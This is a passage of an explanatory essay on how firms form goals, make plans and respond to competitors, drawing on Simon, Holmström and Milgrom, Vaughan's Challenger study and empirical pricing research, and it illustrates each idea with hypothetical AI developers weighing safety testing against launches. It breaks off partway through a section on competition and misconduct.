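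The predictions depend on who the managers are. A firm will give up profit for whatever its managers want, and will give up more if they own few shares and nobody watches them closely. What they want need not be selfish. If the founder wanted an extra month of safety tests instead of an office, the tests too would cost her less after she had sold half the company, and investors who cared only about money would want directors to stop her.

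### Goals as bargains

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that managers could find the most profitable course even if they wanted to, because they have too little time and information. He proposed that they satisfice, meaning they accept the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A manager who needs a warehouse might decide that it must cost under $20,000 a month and be within an hour of the port, then rent the first one that qualifies.

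Profit then becomes one requirement among several. On this view, a firm has to reach some critical level of profit, after which other goals take priority, according to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*. In his 1964 paper *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*, Simon treated the whole set of requirements as the goal. Suppose an AI developer wants a model that is ready by spring, stays within budget and passes its safety tests. The sales staff may call the spring launch the goal and safety a constraint on it, and the safety staff may say the reverse, but both could still agree on exactly which models to release.

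Jensen and Meckling thought that many readers had misunderstood Simon. Someone who stops searching because further search would cost more than it is worth is still maximising. In practice, though, a satisficing firm should look for improvements only when its results fall below target, whereas a maximiser would adopt a cheap improvement at any time. Economists have measured many cases in which firms failed to adopt cheap improvements.

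Simon and his colleagues Richard Cyert and James March all tried to understand how people make decisions in the real world (Augier 2009, *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*). Simon was mainly concerned with the limits of people's reasoning, while Cyert and March were more interested in disagreement. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described a firm as a coalition of people who have their own goals and share no consistent set of goals. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, explains that the members hold such a coalition together by making deals, in which they often offer one another promises about policy instead of money. His example is a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance.

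An AI developer could acquire a goal in the same way. Suppose the head of safety research agrees not to oppose an early launch, and in return the chief executive promises her team a tenth of the company's computing power. The promise goes into next year's budget, and other managers plan around it. The company now has a commitment to safety research that may remain after the launch, and even after both of them have left.

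Cyert and March thought that firms leave many conflicts unresolved. Firms live with these conflicts partly by attending to goals one after another. A factory under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers may do one this month and the other the next, without anyone deciding which matters more. Spare money also lets a firm meet competing demands in good years, though the conflicts come back in bad ones. Departments also slant the information they pass on, and the people who receive it learn to discount it. Gibbons quotes Cyert and March's impression that most managers spend more time managing their coalition than dealing with the outside world.

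In his Nobel lecture, Simon quoted the economist Edward Mason, who had doubted in 1952 that these newer concepts of the firm were much better for economic analysis than the old idea of the entrepreneur. For many purposes, Mason's doubt was reasonable. Economists can predict how a beer tax will affect the price of beer without studying the brewery's internal bargains. But to forecast whether one company will delay a particular release, they may need to know who has promised what to whom.

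### Paying for what can be measured

A firm's leaders may want two things but get only one because of how they pay their staff. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this can happen in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employee who divides her effort between tasks, some of which are much easier to measure than others.

Suppose an employee of an AI developer can spend her time winning customers or looking for dangerous faults in a model. Her employer can count sales but cannot tell how hard she has looked for faults. She would rather work than sit idle up to 40 hours a week, and beyond that each further hour is more tiresome than the last. The two kinds of work are equally tiring. If she spends s hours on sales and f hours on safety, and effectively earns a bonus of b for each hour spent on sales, her week is worth

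salary + b·s − C(s + f)

where C is the burden of work, which is lowest at 40 hours.

With no bonus, she works 40 hours and does not mind how she divides them, so she has no reason to refuse if her employer asks for 20 hours of sales and 20 of safety work. If the employer offers even a small bonus for sales, she moves every hour from safety to sales, because each hour moved adds b to her pay and leaves her just as tired. She also works longer, until the burden of one more hour equals the bonus. The employer gets perhaps 45 hours of sales work and no safety work. If the company cannot do without the safety work, it is better off paying a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom suggested that this helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the work well.

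The result is less extreme if the employee cares about safety herself, or if careful testing also makes the model easier to sell. An employer can also give the tasks to different people, so that the sales staff earn bonuses and the safety staff earn salaries. This protects the hours spent on safety, but the two groups may want different launch dates, and managers have to settle the date by bargaining. Gibbons quotes Holmström's conclusion, after 25 years of work on incentives, that strong financial rewards inside firms "can be very dysfunctional" and that employers should sometimes not link pay to performance at all.

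### What company law requires

People often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Supreme Court of Michigan decided in 1919, as evidence that the law obliges companies to maximise profit. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, had stopped paying special dividends although it was very rich. He wanted to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, build a huge new plant and spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to stop the expansion, saying that judges are not business experts.

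The refusal is closer to the courts' usual practice of deferring to directors, which lawyers call the business judgment rule. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs were losing money because the club's president, Philip Wrigley, would not install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would be bad for the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, noting that the state of the neighbourhood might affect attendance and the value of the ballpark. It did not ask for proof that Wrigley had considered this.

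Directors would have a weaker defence in court if they announced that an expensive precaution would never benefit shareholders, unless their company was a public benefit corporation. But judges demand so little of directors that boards probably pursue profit more because of shareholders' votes, their own pay and the need to raise money than because of the law.

Shareholders may not want profit above everything else, either. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that many of them also care about the harm a company does. Friedman had argued that a company should make money and let its shareholders give to good causes if they wish. Hart and Zingales replied that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Suppose a factory earns an extra $1 million by dumping waste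 in a river, and cleaning the river would cost $3 million. Donating the whole $1 million would clean up only a third of the waste. Shareholders who would pay more than 33 cents to prevent a dollar's worth of damage would prefer the factory not to dump it. The argument is even stronger for a catastrophe that no donation could reverse.

Hart and Zingales proposed that shareholders vote on such policies. They also described how a company can end up acting unethically even though most of its owners don't want it to. A bidder who plans to dump the waste can offer slightly more for the shares than they would be worth if the company stayed clean. Each small shareholder knows her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she may as well sell. It is uncertain how much shareholders' consciences affect what companies do in practice, partly because many people own shares through funds that vote on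 their behalf.

### Inferring a firm's aims

Outsiders can learn something from what a firm's managers announce, although Friedman would have looked only at what they do. Narrow promises are more informative than broad statements of purpose, such as several AI developers' stated aim of benefiting humanity, which are compatible with almost any decision. If a developer promises to finish certain named tests before every release, someone in the company probably bargained for that promise and will notice and object if the company breaks it.

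Pay schemes show what managers have a personal reason to do. If a chief executive's bonus depends on revenue, or sales staff earn large commissions, Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that work nobody measures will suffer, whatever the company's stated priorities. It is harder to interpret why a company pays no bonus for safety. The board may not care about safety, or it may have chosen flat salaries because it realised that nobody can measure safety well.

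The best evidence of a firm's aims comes from decisions in which it had to give up one aim for another. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months while a rival takes its customers, its managers have accepted lost sales for some reason. That reason may still have been profit, since they might have feared lawsuits or a damaged reputation, so a single delay does not show what they value most. Several decisions made under different conditions are better evidence. A rich company can afford both safety tests and a quick launch, so its managers may never have had to rank them. When money runs short they have to choose, and an observer can see which budget they cut first.

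## How do firms make plans and carry them out?

Two breweries that both want profits may respond differently to a tax on glass bottles if one has just signed a ten-year contract for bottles. Forecasting what a firm will do therefore requires knowing its existing plans and how reliably its staff carry them out, as well as its aims.

### Plans as partial commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential theory of what plans are for. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Unlike an idealised agent, a real agent cannot work out the best course of action afresh at every moment, and the world may change while it deliberates in ways that invalidate its conclusions.

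Someone who has decided to attend a meeting at two o'clock stops weighing other uses of her afternoon and works out how to get there. She ignores options that would make her miss it and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will go. Her plan can also be partial. She may decide to buy a book on the way but leave open whether to pay by card, since details fixed far in advance often turn out to be useless.

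Plans save thought only if people rarely reconsider them. But people can't foresee everything when they plan, so they must sometimes reconsider. Bratman and colleagues designed an artificial agent with two mechanisms to handle this. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override determines when the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps reopening its plans, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on when it should have stopped.

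Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model in April. Its staff reserve computing power, brief customers and stop discussing whether June would be better. The company's safety framework could require managers to reconsider the date if tests show that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They might look at the result and still choose April. It would be more dangerous if the framework didn't cover a warning that should change their minds, because they might never discuss it.

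### From one planner to a company

Bratman extended his theory to organisations in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). He had earlier studied small groups, such as two people singing a duet, as Roth (2023) explains in a review of the book. Each singer intends that they sing it together and fits her plans to the other's. Most of a company's staff share no such intention. Bratman instead describes an institution as a set of modules. People within a module may act together, and rules of procedure settle conflicts between modules, as when a budget committee decides between research and sales.

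Only some of the staff have to be committed to these rules. The rest may follow them for convenience or to avoid trouble. So Strudler's electrician, who never promised to support whatever the executives decide, is not a problem for Bratman.

Once the procedure produces a decision, such as to open a plant in Texas, the decision works much like a person's intention. Staff look for ways to carry it out and turn down projects that conflict with it. Bratman concludes that the company really intends to open the plant, even if it has no agreed reason to. In his example, a medical supply company decides to send supplies to a country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, while others want to keep promises to donors or obey the law.

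Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, objects that we need to know an institution's reasons to judge it. If two companies have the same green policy, but one always puts profit first while the other has a record of accepting lower returns to protect the environment, only the second deserves praise. Writing a reason into the policy does not show that it is the real one, since an oil company might say that it is protecting birds in a river delta when it only wants to attract green investors.

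Brown is concerned with praise and blame, but the objection matters at least as much for forecasting. If investors stopped checking on the birds, the company that cared only about profit would probably drop its policy, and the other would probably keep it. Bratman's theory helps explain why a plan lasts while conditions stay the same, but it is less helpful for predicting what happens when the plan's supporters lose their various reasons for it.

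### Budgets, contracts and sunk costs

In most companies, according to Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, headquarters sets performance targets and capital budgets, and division managers adapt and experiment within them. A budget is therefore a partial plan. An AI developer that sets aside $40 million for safety tests has decided how much to spend but not which tests to run. The budget also filters ideas. A manager who has a good idea in July may be told there is no money until next year, without anyone comparing her idea with the projects already in the budget.

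Contracts and past investments hold a company to its plans by changing what it would gain from abandoning them. Suppose a company is building a data centre for $5 billion and has already spent $3 billion that it cannot recover. It then learns that the finished building will be worth only $4 billion. It would not have started if it had known this, but it should still finish, because another $2 billion will buy something worth $4 billion. If it finishes, it loses $1 billion in total, compared with $3 billion if it stops.

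Managers sometimes continue with a failing project because they don't want to admit a mistake, and outsiders may struggle to tell this from continuing for a good reason. In either case, an observer who knows what a company has already built and which contracts it has signed can often predict its next few years better than one who knows only its aims.

### Strategies that nobody chose

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, place eight types of strategy along a continuum. At one end is a deliberate strategy, which leaders choose and staff then carry out, as people usually imagine companies working. At the other end is an emergent strategy, a pattern in what a company does that nobody intended in advance. An umbrella strategy falls between the two, with leaders setting broad limits and other people deciding what to do within them.

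A company's actions can drift far from its leaders' intentions, as Intel's did in the 1980s. Intel began as a maker of memory chips, and in the early 1980s its leaders still saw memory as central to the business. But when factory space was short, the company gave it to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from. As memory chips became a low-margin commodity, this rule gradually moved production to other chips, while memory kept a large share of the research budget. By the time Intel's executives decided to leave the main memory business in 1985, the factories were already making far fewer memory chips.

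An outsider would have inferred from Intel's factories that it meant to leave the memory business, but from its research budget that it meant to stay. The allocation rule turned out well, but that does not show that anyone had planned the change. Chia and Holt argue more generally in *Strategy, Intentionality and Success* that strategic success can come from shared habits and practices rather than a deliberate plan.

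### Routines and the search for better ones

Intel's rule was a routine, a way of doing things that an organisation repeats without making a new decision each time. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter based the theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) on routines. They compared routines to genes, because routines last, differ from firm to firm and spread as the firms that use them grow. The fact that routines last fills a gap in Alchian's argument about survival, because competition can favour good methods only if firms keep the same methods long enough for the results to show.

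A routine can preserve knowledge that no single employee has. A car factory can build a car every minute even if nobody there knows how to build a whole one, because each worker knows her own part and when to do it. Nelson and Winter also described routines as truces. If the safety staff at an AI developer always get two weeks with a new model, nobody argues about how long they should get. A manager who proposes one week, or four, restarts the argument, so managers may keep a routine even if they suspect it is a poor one.

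In Nelson and Winter's models, firms satisfice. They keep their current methods until profits fall too low, then search by varying what they already do or copying other firms, and switch only if they find something better. The search usually stays close to existing practice, so firms can easily miss a much better method that would require them to change several things at once.

A firm's measurements determine which problems set off a search. Managers who watch sales and costs will notice within weeks that customers are leaving. They may not notice a danger that has not yet affected sales or costs, and their routines will then stay the same while it grows.

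### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known comparison of ways to explain an organisation's behaviour. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) applies three models to the events of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Allison wrote about governments, but the models apply equally well to firms.

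The unitary-actor model applies the intentional stance to a country by treating its government as a single decision-maker that picks the best means to its ends. On this view, the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less likely than an air strike to start a war.

The organisational model treats what a government does as the output of large organisations that follow their routines. It explains why the Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but then built the launch sites in its usual layout with little camouflage, so that American analysts recognised them in aerial photographs. A single careful planner is unlikely to have done this, but construction crews might well have built the sites as they always had at home.

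The bargaining model explains a decision as the result of a struggle between officials who have different interests and see different sides of the problem. Allison, as quoted by the website Wikisum, attributed such results to "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion". Under this model, the blockade might have been the option that enough of President Kennedy's advisers could accept, even if few had wanted it at first.

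Allison's three models have been influential, but Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, conclude that all three need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the original edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The models also overlap. A rational leader may set up the routines, and officials may bargain over which routine to use. Someone who chooses between the models after the event can explain almost anything, so they are more useful for deciding beforehand what to look for.

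### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets came in sections, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections against hot gas. Rubber springs back into shape more slowly when it is cold, and the forecast for the night before the launch was 22°F (−5.5°C).

That evening, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people in three places discussed the weather by telephone. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled the engineers and told NASA it could launch.

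If NASA was a unitary actor, it weighed the risk against its schedule and budget, and gambled. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes a similar conventional account, in which managers under pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. But this gamble would have been terrible even for an agency that cared only about its schedule. NASA could have waited a few days for warmer weather, whereas the accident grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years. A rational NASA would have launched only if it believed the risk was small. The unitary-actor model allows for this mistaken belief but does not explain where it came from.

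In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) looks for the explanation in the routines of the engineers and managers, tracing how they dealt with the O-rings from 1981 onwards. Hot gas was not supposed to damage these seals at all. When it did, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for example by using heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA found it easier to accept damage on the next flight, and it came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

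Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Behaviour that outsiders would see as a clear departure from safe practice becomes normal to the people who work with it every day. This can happen without anyone breaking rules or hiding anything. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan attributed the launch to NASA's "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger".

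The organisation also failed to put together what its members knew. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), an American health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, mentions that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation and that people explained away unwelcome test results. The engineers on the call did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Yet a presidential commission later found that all four of the coldest launches had damaged O-rings, but only three of about twenty warmer ones did. The people on the call had looked for a pattern only among the flights with damage. Brown argues that an institution's evidence cannot simply be everything that any of its members knows. This case shows why, since NASA and Thiokol had the figures but nobody who could stop the launch had concluded from them that cold made O-ring damage more likely.

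The bargaining model focuses on the call itself. NASA was an important customer of Thiokol's, and a senior Thiokol executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but some of the engineers felt they were now being asked to prove it was unsafe. Vaughan is more sympathetic to the managers, and thinks they were applying their usual demand for numerical evidence to a recommendation that lacked it. These explanations are hard to separate, because the usual standard of evidence also favoured the side that wanted to launch.

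Vaughan's account seems the strongest because it explains the belief that the other two models simply assume. It also fits the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which Vaughan attributes to a similar decision-making process. But she chose her case knowing that it had ended in disaster. Many organisations presumably accept small deviations for years without any disaster, and few sociologists study them, so the two accidents do not show how often accepting deviations leads to disaster.

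The choice of model also affects which remedy looks sensible. Heavier penalties for accidents might deter a gambler, but they would do little to deter people who sincerely believed that a launch was safe. Those people might have needed a reviewer from outside the project, who had not spent five years getting used to damaged seals. If the main problem was bargaining, giving the engineers a veto would have been better.

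### How close do firms come to maximising profit?

Spectacular failures are a poor guide to how well firms run their everyday business. Economists have tried to measure this by calculating what a profit-maximising firm would do and comparing it with what real firms did.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied American food stores, drugstores and mass merchandisers in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019). They estimated how strongly customers at each store responded to prices, then worked out the most profitable price for each store. Most chains charged nearly the same prices everywhere, even though their stores served very different customers and faced different competition. They estimated that uniform pricing cost the median chain about $16 million a year in profit compared with setting prices store by store. Differences in average prices between chains were broadly what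 profit maximisation would predict, so the chains seemed to get their overall price level about right.

During the recession that began in 2007, falling house prices in one county affected shop prices in distant counties where the same chains had stores. An economist who modelled each shop as a separate profit-maximiser would not have expected this.

Uniform prices are not always a mistake, however. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that chains worried about their brand image, though they also mentioned managers' inertia. Competition may be another reason for uniform prices. Simulations suggest that electronics chains, which face rivals in most of their markets, earn more from national prices than from local ones, while a discount chain with fewer nearby rivals would earn more from local prices.

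Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied a market where the best decision is easier to calculate. Electricity companies in Texas submitted a schedule for each hour showing how much power they would sell at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller had detailed data on the companies' costs and bids, so they could estimate each company's most profitable schedule and compare it with the one it submitted.

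Companies with a lot at stake came close to the most profitable bids. Smaller companies submitted schedules that were much too steep, meaning they offered little extra power unless the price rose a lot. A company with an idle generator that costs $30 an hour to run for each unit of power would profit by selling at $40, but a company with a steep schedule might sell almost nothing at that price. Over the market's first year and a half, the City of Garland's utility captured only 13% of the profit it could have made by bidding well rather than staying out, and Tenaska Frontier Partners captured 5%.

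The small companies may have reasonably decided to do without skilled traders, since a trading team costs much the same whether it sells a little power or a lot. The evidence on whether they learned from experience is mixed. Hortacsu and Puller reported in an early version of the study, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, that smaller companies moved closer to the best bids over time. But later evidence from the same market indicates that overly steep bids were as common in the second year as in the first.

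Skill at making profits did not always benefit the public. The large companies skilfully used their power over prices, which made the market less efficient, as did the small companies' clumsy bids.

The cost of expertise is a less convincing excuse for the firms in a randomised trial in India. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues studied 17 large textile firms between 2008 and 2011. They randomly chose plants to receive five months of free advice from a consulting company on practices such as tracking defects, organising stock and holding daily meetings. The control plants received only a short diagnosis of their problems.

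| Result of the advice | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Quality defects | Down by about a third |
| Stock held | Down by about a sixth |
| Output | Up 9.4% |
| Productivity | Up 16.6% |
| Annual profit | Up about $325,000 |

The figures come from Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, which also reports that the advice would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates. At that price, it would have paid for itself in about nine months. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 17 firms, but the firms had clearly been missing something valuable.

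J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* explains that many firms had never heard of the less common practices. They knew about simple ones, such as recording defects, but apparently did not believe these would raise profits. Bloom and colleagues also found that competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because better managers had too little time to expand and take their customers. This is direct evidence that the argument from survival can fail.

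*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports what several of the researchers found when they returned in 2017. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Managers often blamed staff turnover and a shortage of directors' time. Firms can lose even profitable new routines when the people who cared about them leave.

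### When to treat a firm as a single actor

The unitary-actor model works best for frequent decisions with a lot of money at stake and quick results. Large electricity companies in Texas, for example, bid every hour and soon saw how much they earned. The model also predicts broad patterns better than details. It predicts which supermarket chains will be expensive, but not that a chain will charge the same for soup in a rich suburb and a poor town.

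On this evidence, someone who assumes that an AI developer wants revenue and understands its options should often correctly predict some of its decisions, such as those about pricing and large computing contracts. The developer can see within days whether a price cut brings in customers, and its most senior people are likely to argue over a contract for billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

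The model is much less reliable for precautions against rare disasters. A developer might release ten AI models with the same minor fault and suffer no harm, and its staff could take this as proof that the fault does not matter. One team may know something that would change another team's mind without sharing it, and tests may stay the same because nobody wants to reopen an argument about them. A forecaster who assumed the company would protect itself from ruin would then be too optimistic, even if everyone in the company wanted to avoid it.

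Commercial success is therefore weak evidence of how well a company will handle such a danger. To judge that, an outsider would have to find out who hears about a bad test result, whether that person can delay a release, and what happened the last time somebody tried.

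## How do firms respond to competitors?

The electricity companies in Texas could not work out their best bids from their own costs alone, because the price each one got also depended on what the others bid. Most large firms face the same difficulty. A company that cuts its price gains many customers if its rivals keep their prices the same, but few if they match the cut. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

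### Best response and equilibrium

A firm's best response is whatever would earn it the most, given what its rivals are doing. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar chatbot subscriptions, and each customer costs $6 a month to serve. If Alder charges $a a month and Birch charges $b, Alder has

60 − 2a + b

thousand customers. Alder loses 2,000 customers for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains 1,000 for every dollar Birch adds. Its monthly profit, in thousands of dollars, is (a − 6)(60 − 2a + b), which is highest when a = 18 + b/4. Birch's position is the same with the letters swapped.

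If Birch charges $40, Alder does best to charge $28. Birch's best response to $28 is $25, and Alder's best response to $25 is $24.25. The price changes get smaller with each response, and the prices approach $24. Once both companies charge $24, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns $648,000 a month. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each firm's choice is its best response to the others. Pakes (2018), in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, calls this a "rest point", because at any other prices at least one firm has a reason to change its price.

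An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the firms. If Alder and Birch both charged $33, each would earn $729,000, but either could earn more by undercutting the other. Some markets have several equilibria, and which one the firms reach may depend on who moved first and how the others reacted.

### Matching and retreating

When Birch cuts its price by $4, Alder's best response is to cut its own by $1. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, distinguishes between strategic complements, where one firm's move makes its rivals want to move the same way, and strategic substitutes, where it makes them want to do the opposite. Prices are usually complements. Output is often a substitute, because when one firm produces more, it lowers the price they all get.

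Imagine two mines that sell identical salt. The profit on each ton is $120, less $1 for every thousand tons they sell between them. In equilibrium, each mine sells 40,000 tons and makes $1.6 million. If one mine first digs enough shafts to commit itself to selling 60,000 tons, the other's best response is to cut back to 30,000. Profit per ton falls from $40 to $30, but the mine that expanded makes $1.8 million and its rival makes $900,000.

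This works only if the rival can see the shafts and believes they will stay in use. Once the rival has cut back, the first mine would earn more by selling 45,000 tons than 60,000, so an announcement alone would not convince it.

In many industries, firms build factories or data centres first and compete on price later. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, proved that, under mild assumptions about demand, two such firms end up with the same output and prices as if they had simply chosen how much to produce. Without limits on capacity, two sellers of an identical product would undercut each other until the price only just covered their costs. So a price war between AI developers would probably be milder while computing power is scarce than after they have all built more than they need.

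### Innovation races

Firms also compete to be first with a new product. In a simple model, two companies compete for a prize worth $400 million, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their total research spending. A company whose rival spends y million dollars does best by spending √(400y) − y million dollars.

| Rival spends | Best response | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $75 million | 75% |
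| $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| $225 million | $75 million | 25% |
| $400 million | Nothing | None |

When two companies compete for a $400 million prize, each spends $100 million in equilibrium. If the prize were four times as large, each would spend four times as much. Adding competitors reduces what each company spends but raises the total, so ten companies would together spend $360 million for the original prize. In models of an AI race, a company can also go faster by skipping precautions.

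The table also shows that a company raises its spending when a small rival does, but cuts its spending when a rival that already spends more increases further. A company with a big enough lead may therefore be able to slow down, because its rivals have stopped trying.

Another reason for a leader to slow down is that a new product would replace its own. Suppose it earns $60 million a year from its current product and would earn $100 million from a better one. If a newcomer developed the better product first, the newcomer would earn $70 million and the leader only $10 million. A leader who sees no serious challenger expects to gain $40 million a year by innovating, so it has less reason to hurry than the newcomer, which would gain $70 million. If the leader thinks the newcomer is about to succeed, it expects to earn $100 million by innovating first and $10 million otherwise, and that $90 million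 difference gives it more reason to hurry than the newcomer has. The leader's pace can therefore depend more on what it believes about its rivals than on how far ahead it really is.

Older theory predicted that tougher competition would reduce innovation by lowering the profits from it. Several studies found the opposite. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile the theory with these findings using a model in which innovation rises with competition and then falls, in an upside-down U.

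The model has two kinds of industry. Where the leading firms are level, tougher competition hurts them more than it would hurt a firm that had pulled ahead, so each tries harder to pull ahead. Where one firm is already behind, tougher competition reduces what that firm would earn by catching up, so it tries less hard. The amount of competition also affects how common each kind of industry is. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries tend to stay level, and a little more competition encourages innovation in them. When competition is fierce, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead and the others are slow to catch up, so most industries have a firm that is behind, and more competition discourages innovation in them.

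*Competition and Innovation* also predicts that the technological gap between leaders and followers widens as competition increases, and that the inverted U is steeper in industries where firms are closely matched. Aghion and colleagues tested the model on the American patents of British firms, and it fitted the data well. But economists who looked for the same pattern among American manufacturers found a mildly negative relationship instead. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, because firms patent some trivial inventions and keep some important ones secret. The theory suggests that closely matched AI developers would respond to more competition with more research, but the curve is an average over many industries and cannot show where any one industry lies on it.

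### How firms learn about rivals

Equilibrium models usually assume that firms already understand their market and each other. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) studies what happened when firms lacked this understanding.

National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity transmission network, must keep the supply's frequency close to 50 hertz. To do this, it pays power stations to let it adjust their output at short notice. Until November 2005, power stations had to provide this service at a fixed price. After that, each company named its own price every month. National Grid had warned that companies would exploit the change, and the price doubled within a year.

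The companies knew their own costs but not how their rivals would bid or how strongly National Grid would respond to price. At first, some experimented with their bids, some followed other companies, and some left their bids unchanged for months. Drax, the largest supplier, hired a trader for this market in 2006 and more than tripled its revenue from it within a year. By February 2007, the average price had risen from £3.10 to £7.20 per megawatt-hour.

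Then two companies that had been bidding too high to win business, Seabank and Barking, cut their bids and took business from Drax, which cut its own. Late in 2007, Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, long enough for its rivals to notice and follow. None did, so Drax lowered its bid again. By the middle of 2009 the price had fallen below £5, and it stayed between £4.30 and £5.10 until the study ended in 2011. Doraszelski and colleagues conclude that the market took three and a half to four years to settle, even though conditions were stable and National Grid published everyone's bids.

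In one family of models of how the companies learned, called fictitious play, each company expects its rivals to bid as they have in the past and chooses its best response. The most accurate versions gave much more weight to recent months than to distant ones, and assumed that companies gradually learned how sensitive National Grid was to price. While prices were falling, these versions missed the average price by about £0.28 a month, compared with £0.53 for a model that assumed equilibrium. After the market settled, the errors were £0.15 for the learning models and £0.17 for the equilibrium model.

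The equilibrium model's later success is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had estimated the companies' costs by assuming that their bids in that period were right on average. None of the models could explain the first 16 months, when companies were experimenting and differed widely from one another.

The companies may have adjusted slowly partly because their mistakes cost them little. Pakes reports that their profits were on average only 3.5% below what they could have earned with full knowledge of demand and of their rivals' bids. Together, these small mistakes still left prices well away from equilibrium.

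An AI developer has less chance to learn this way. Its rivals release new models every few months, which changes the market before anyone has fully understood it. The developer can see what its rivals charge but usually not how long they tested their models. Forecasters should therefore expect a developer to respond to its rivals' recent actions and to guess about what it cannot see.

### Does competition erode standards?

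Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition can spread the kind of bad behaviour by companies that people often blame on greed, even among owners who would rather avoid it. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but will pay for less of it as their incomes fall, as they would with holidays.

Suppose a shoemaker refuses to employ children. If a rival hires them, the rival's costs fall and it can sell shoes for less. The first shoemaker must lower his prices too, so he earns less and is less able to act on his scruples. If competition is tough enough, he must hire children or close.

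The argument applies to misconduct that saves or earns money. A bribe that gets an importer out of paying a tariff cuts his costs, so his competitors have to pay bribes as well. An official who demands a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit makes business more expensive, which gives the victim a reason to complain. (This second kind of corruption can still spread if officials have to buy their own jobs and need bribes to recover the price.)

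People can also use competition as an excuse for doing harm. Someone who cares only about consequences may see no point in refusing if a rival would do the same thing anyway.

Shleifer doubts that appeals to conscience can do much about this, except at firms with profit to spare. Protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand earns it extra profit, but a small subcontractor has none to give up. He is nevertheless optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies demand better conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) note that Montesquieu and other eighteenth-century writers held the opposite view of markets, crediting commerce with creating trust between strangers.

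Shleifer gave examples but no measurements. The best measurements come from *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), which studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Private garages do the testing at a price the state fixes. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so a garage can win customers by cheating, for instance by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer.

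Each additional test site within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's age, mileage and model. Since about 7% of cars failed, roughly one failure in eighty became a pass. The first nearby rival had about three times this effect.

Nearby garages might have passed more cars for some innocent reason, but several comparisons make this unlikely:

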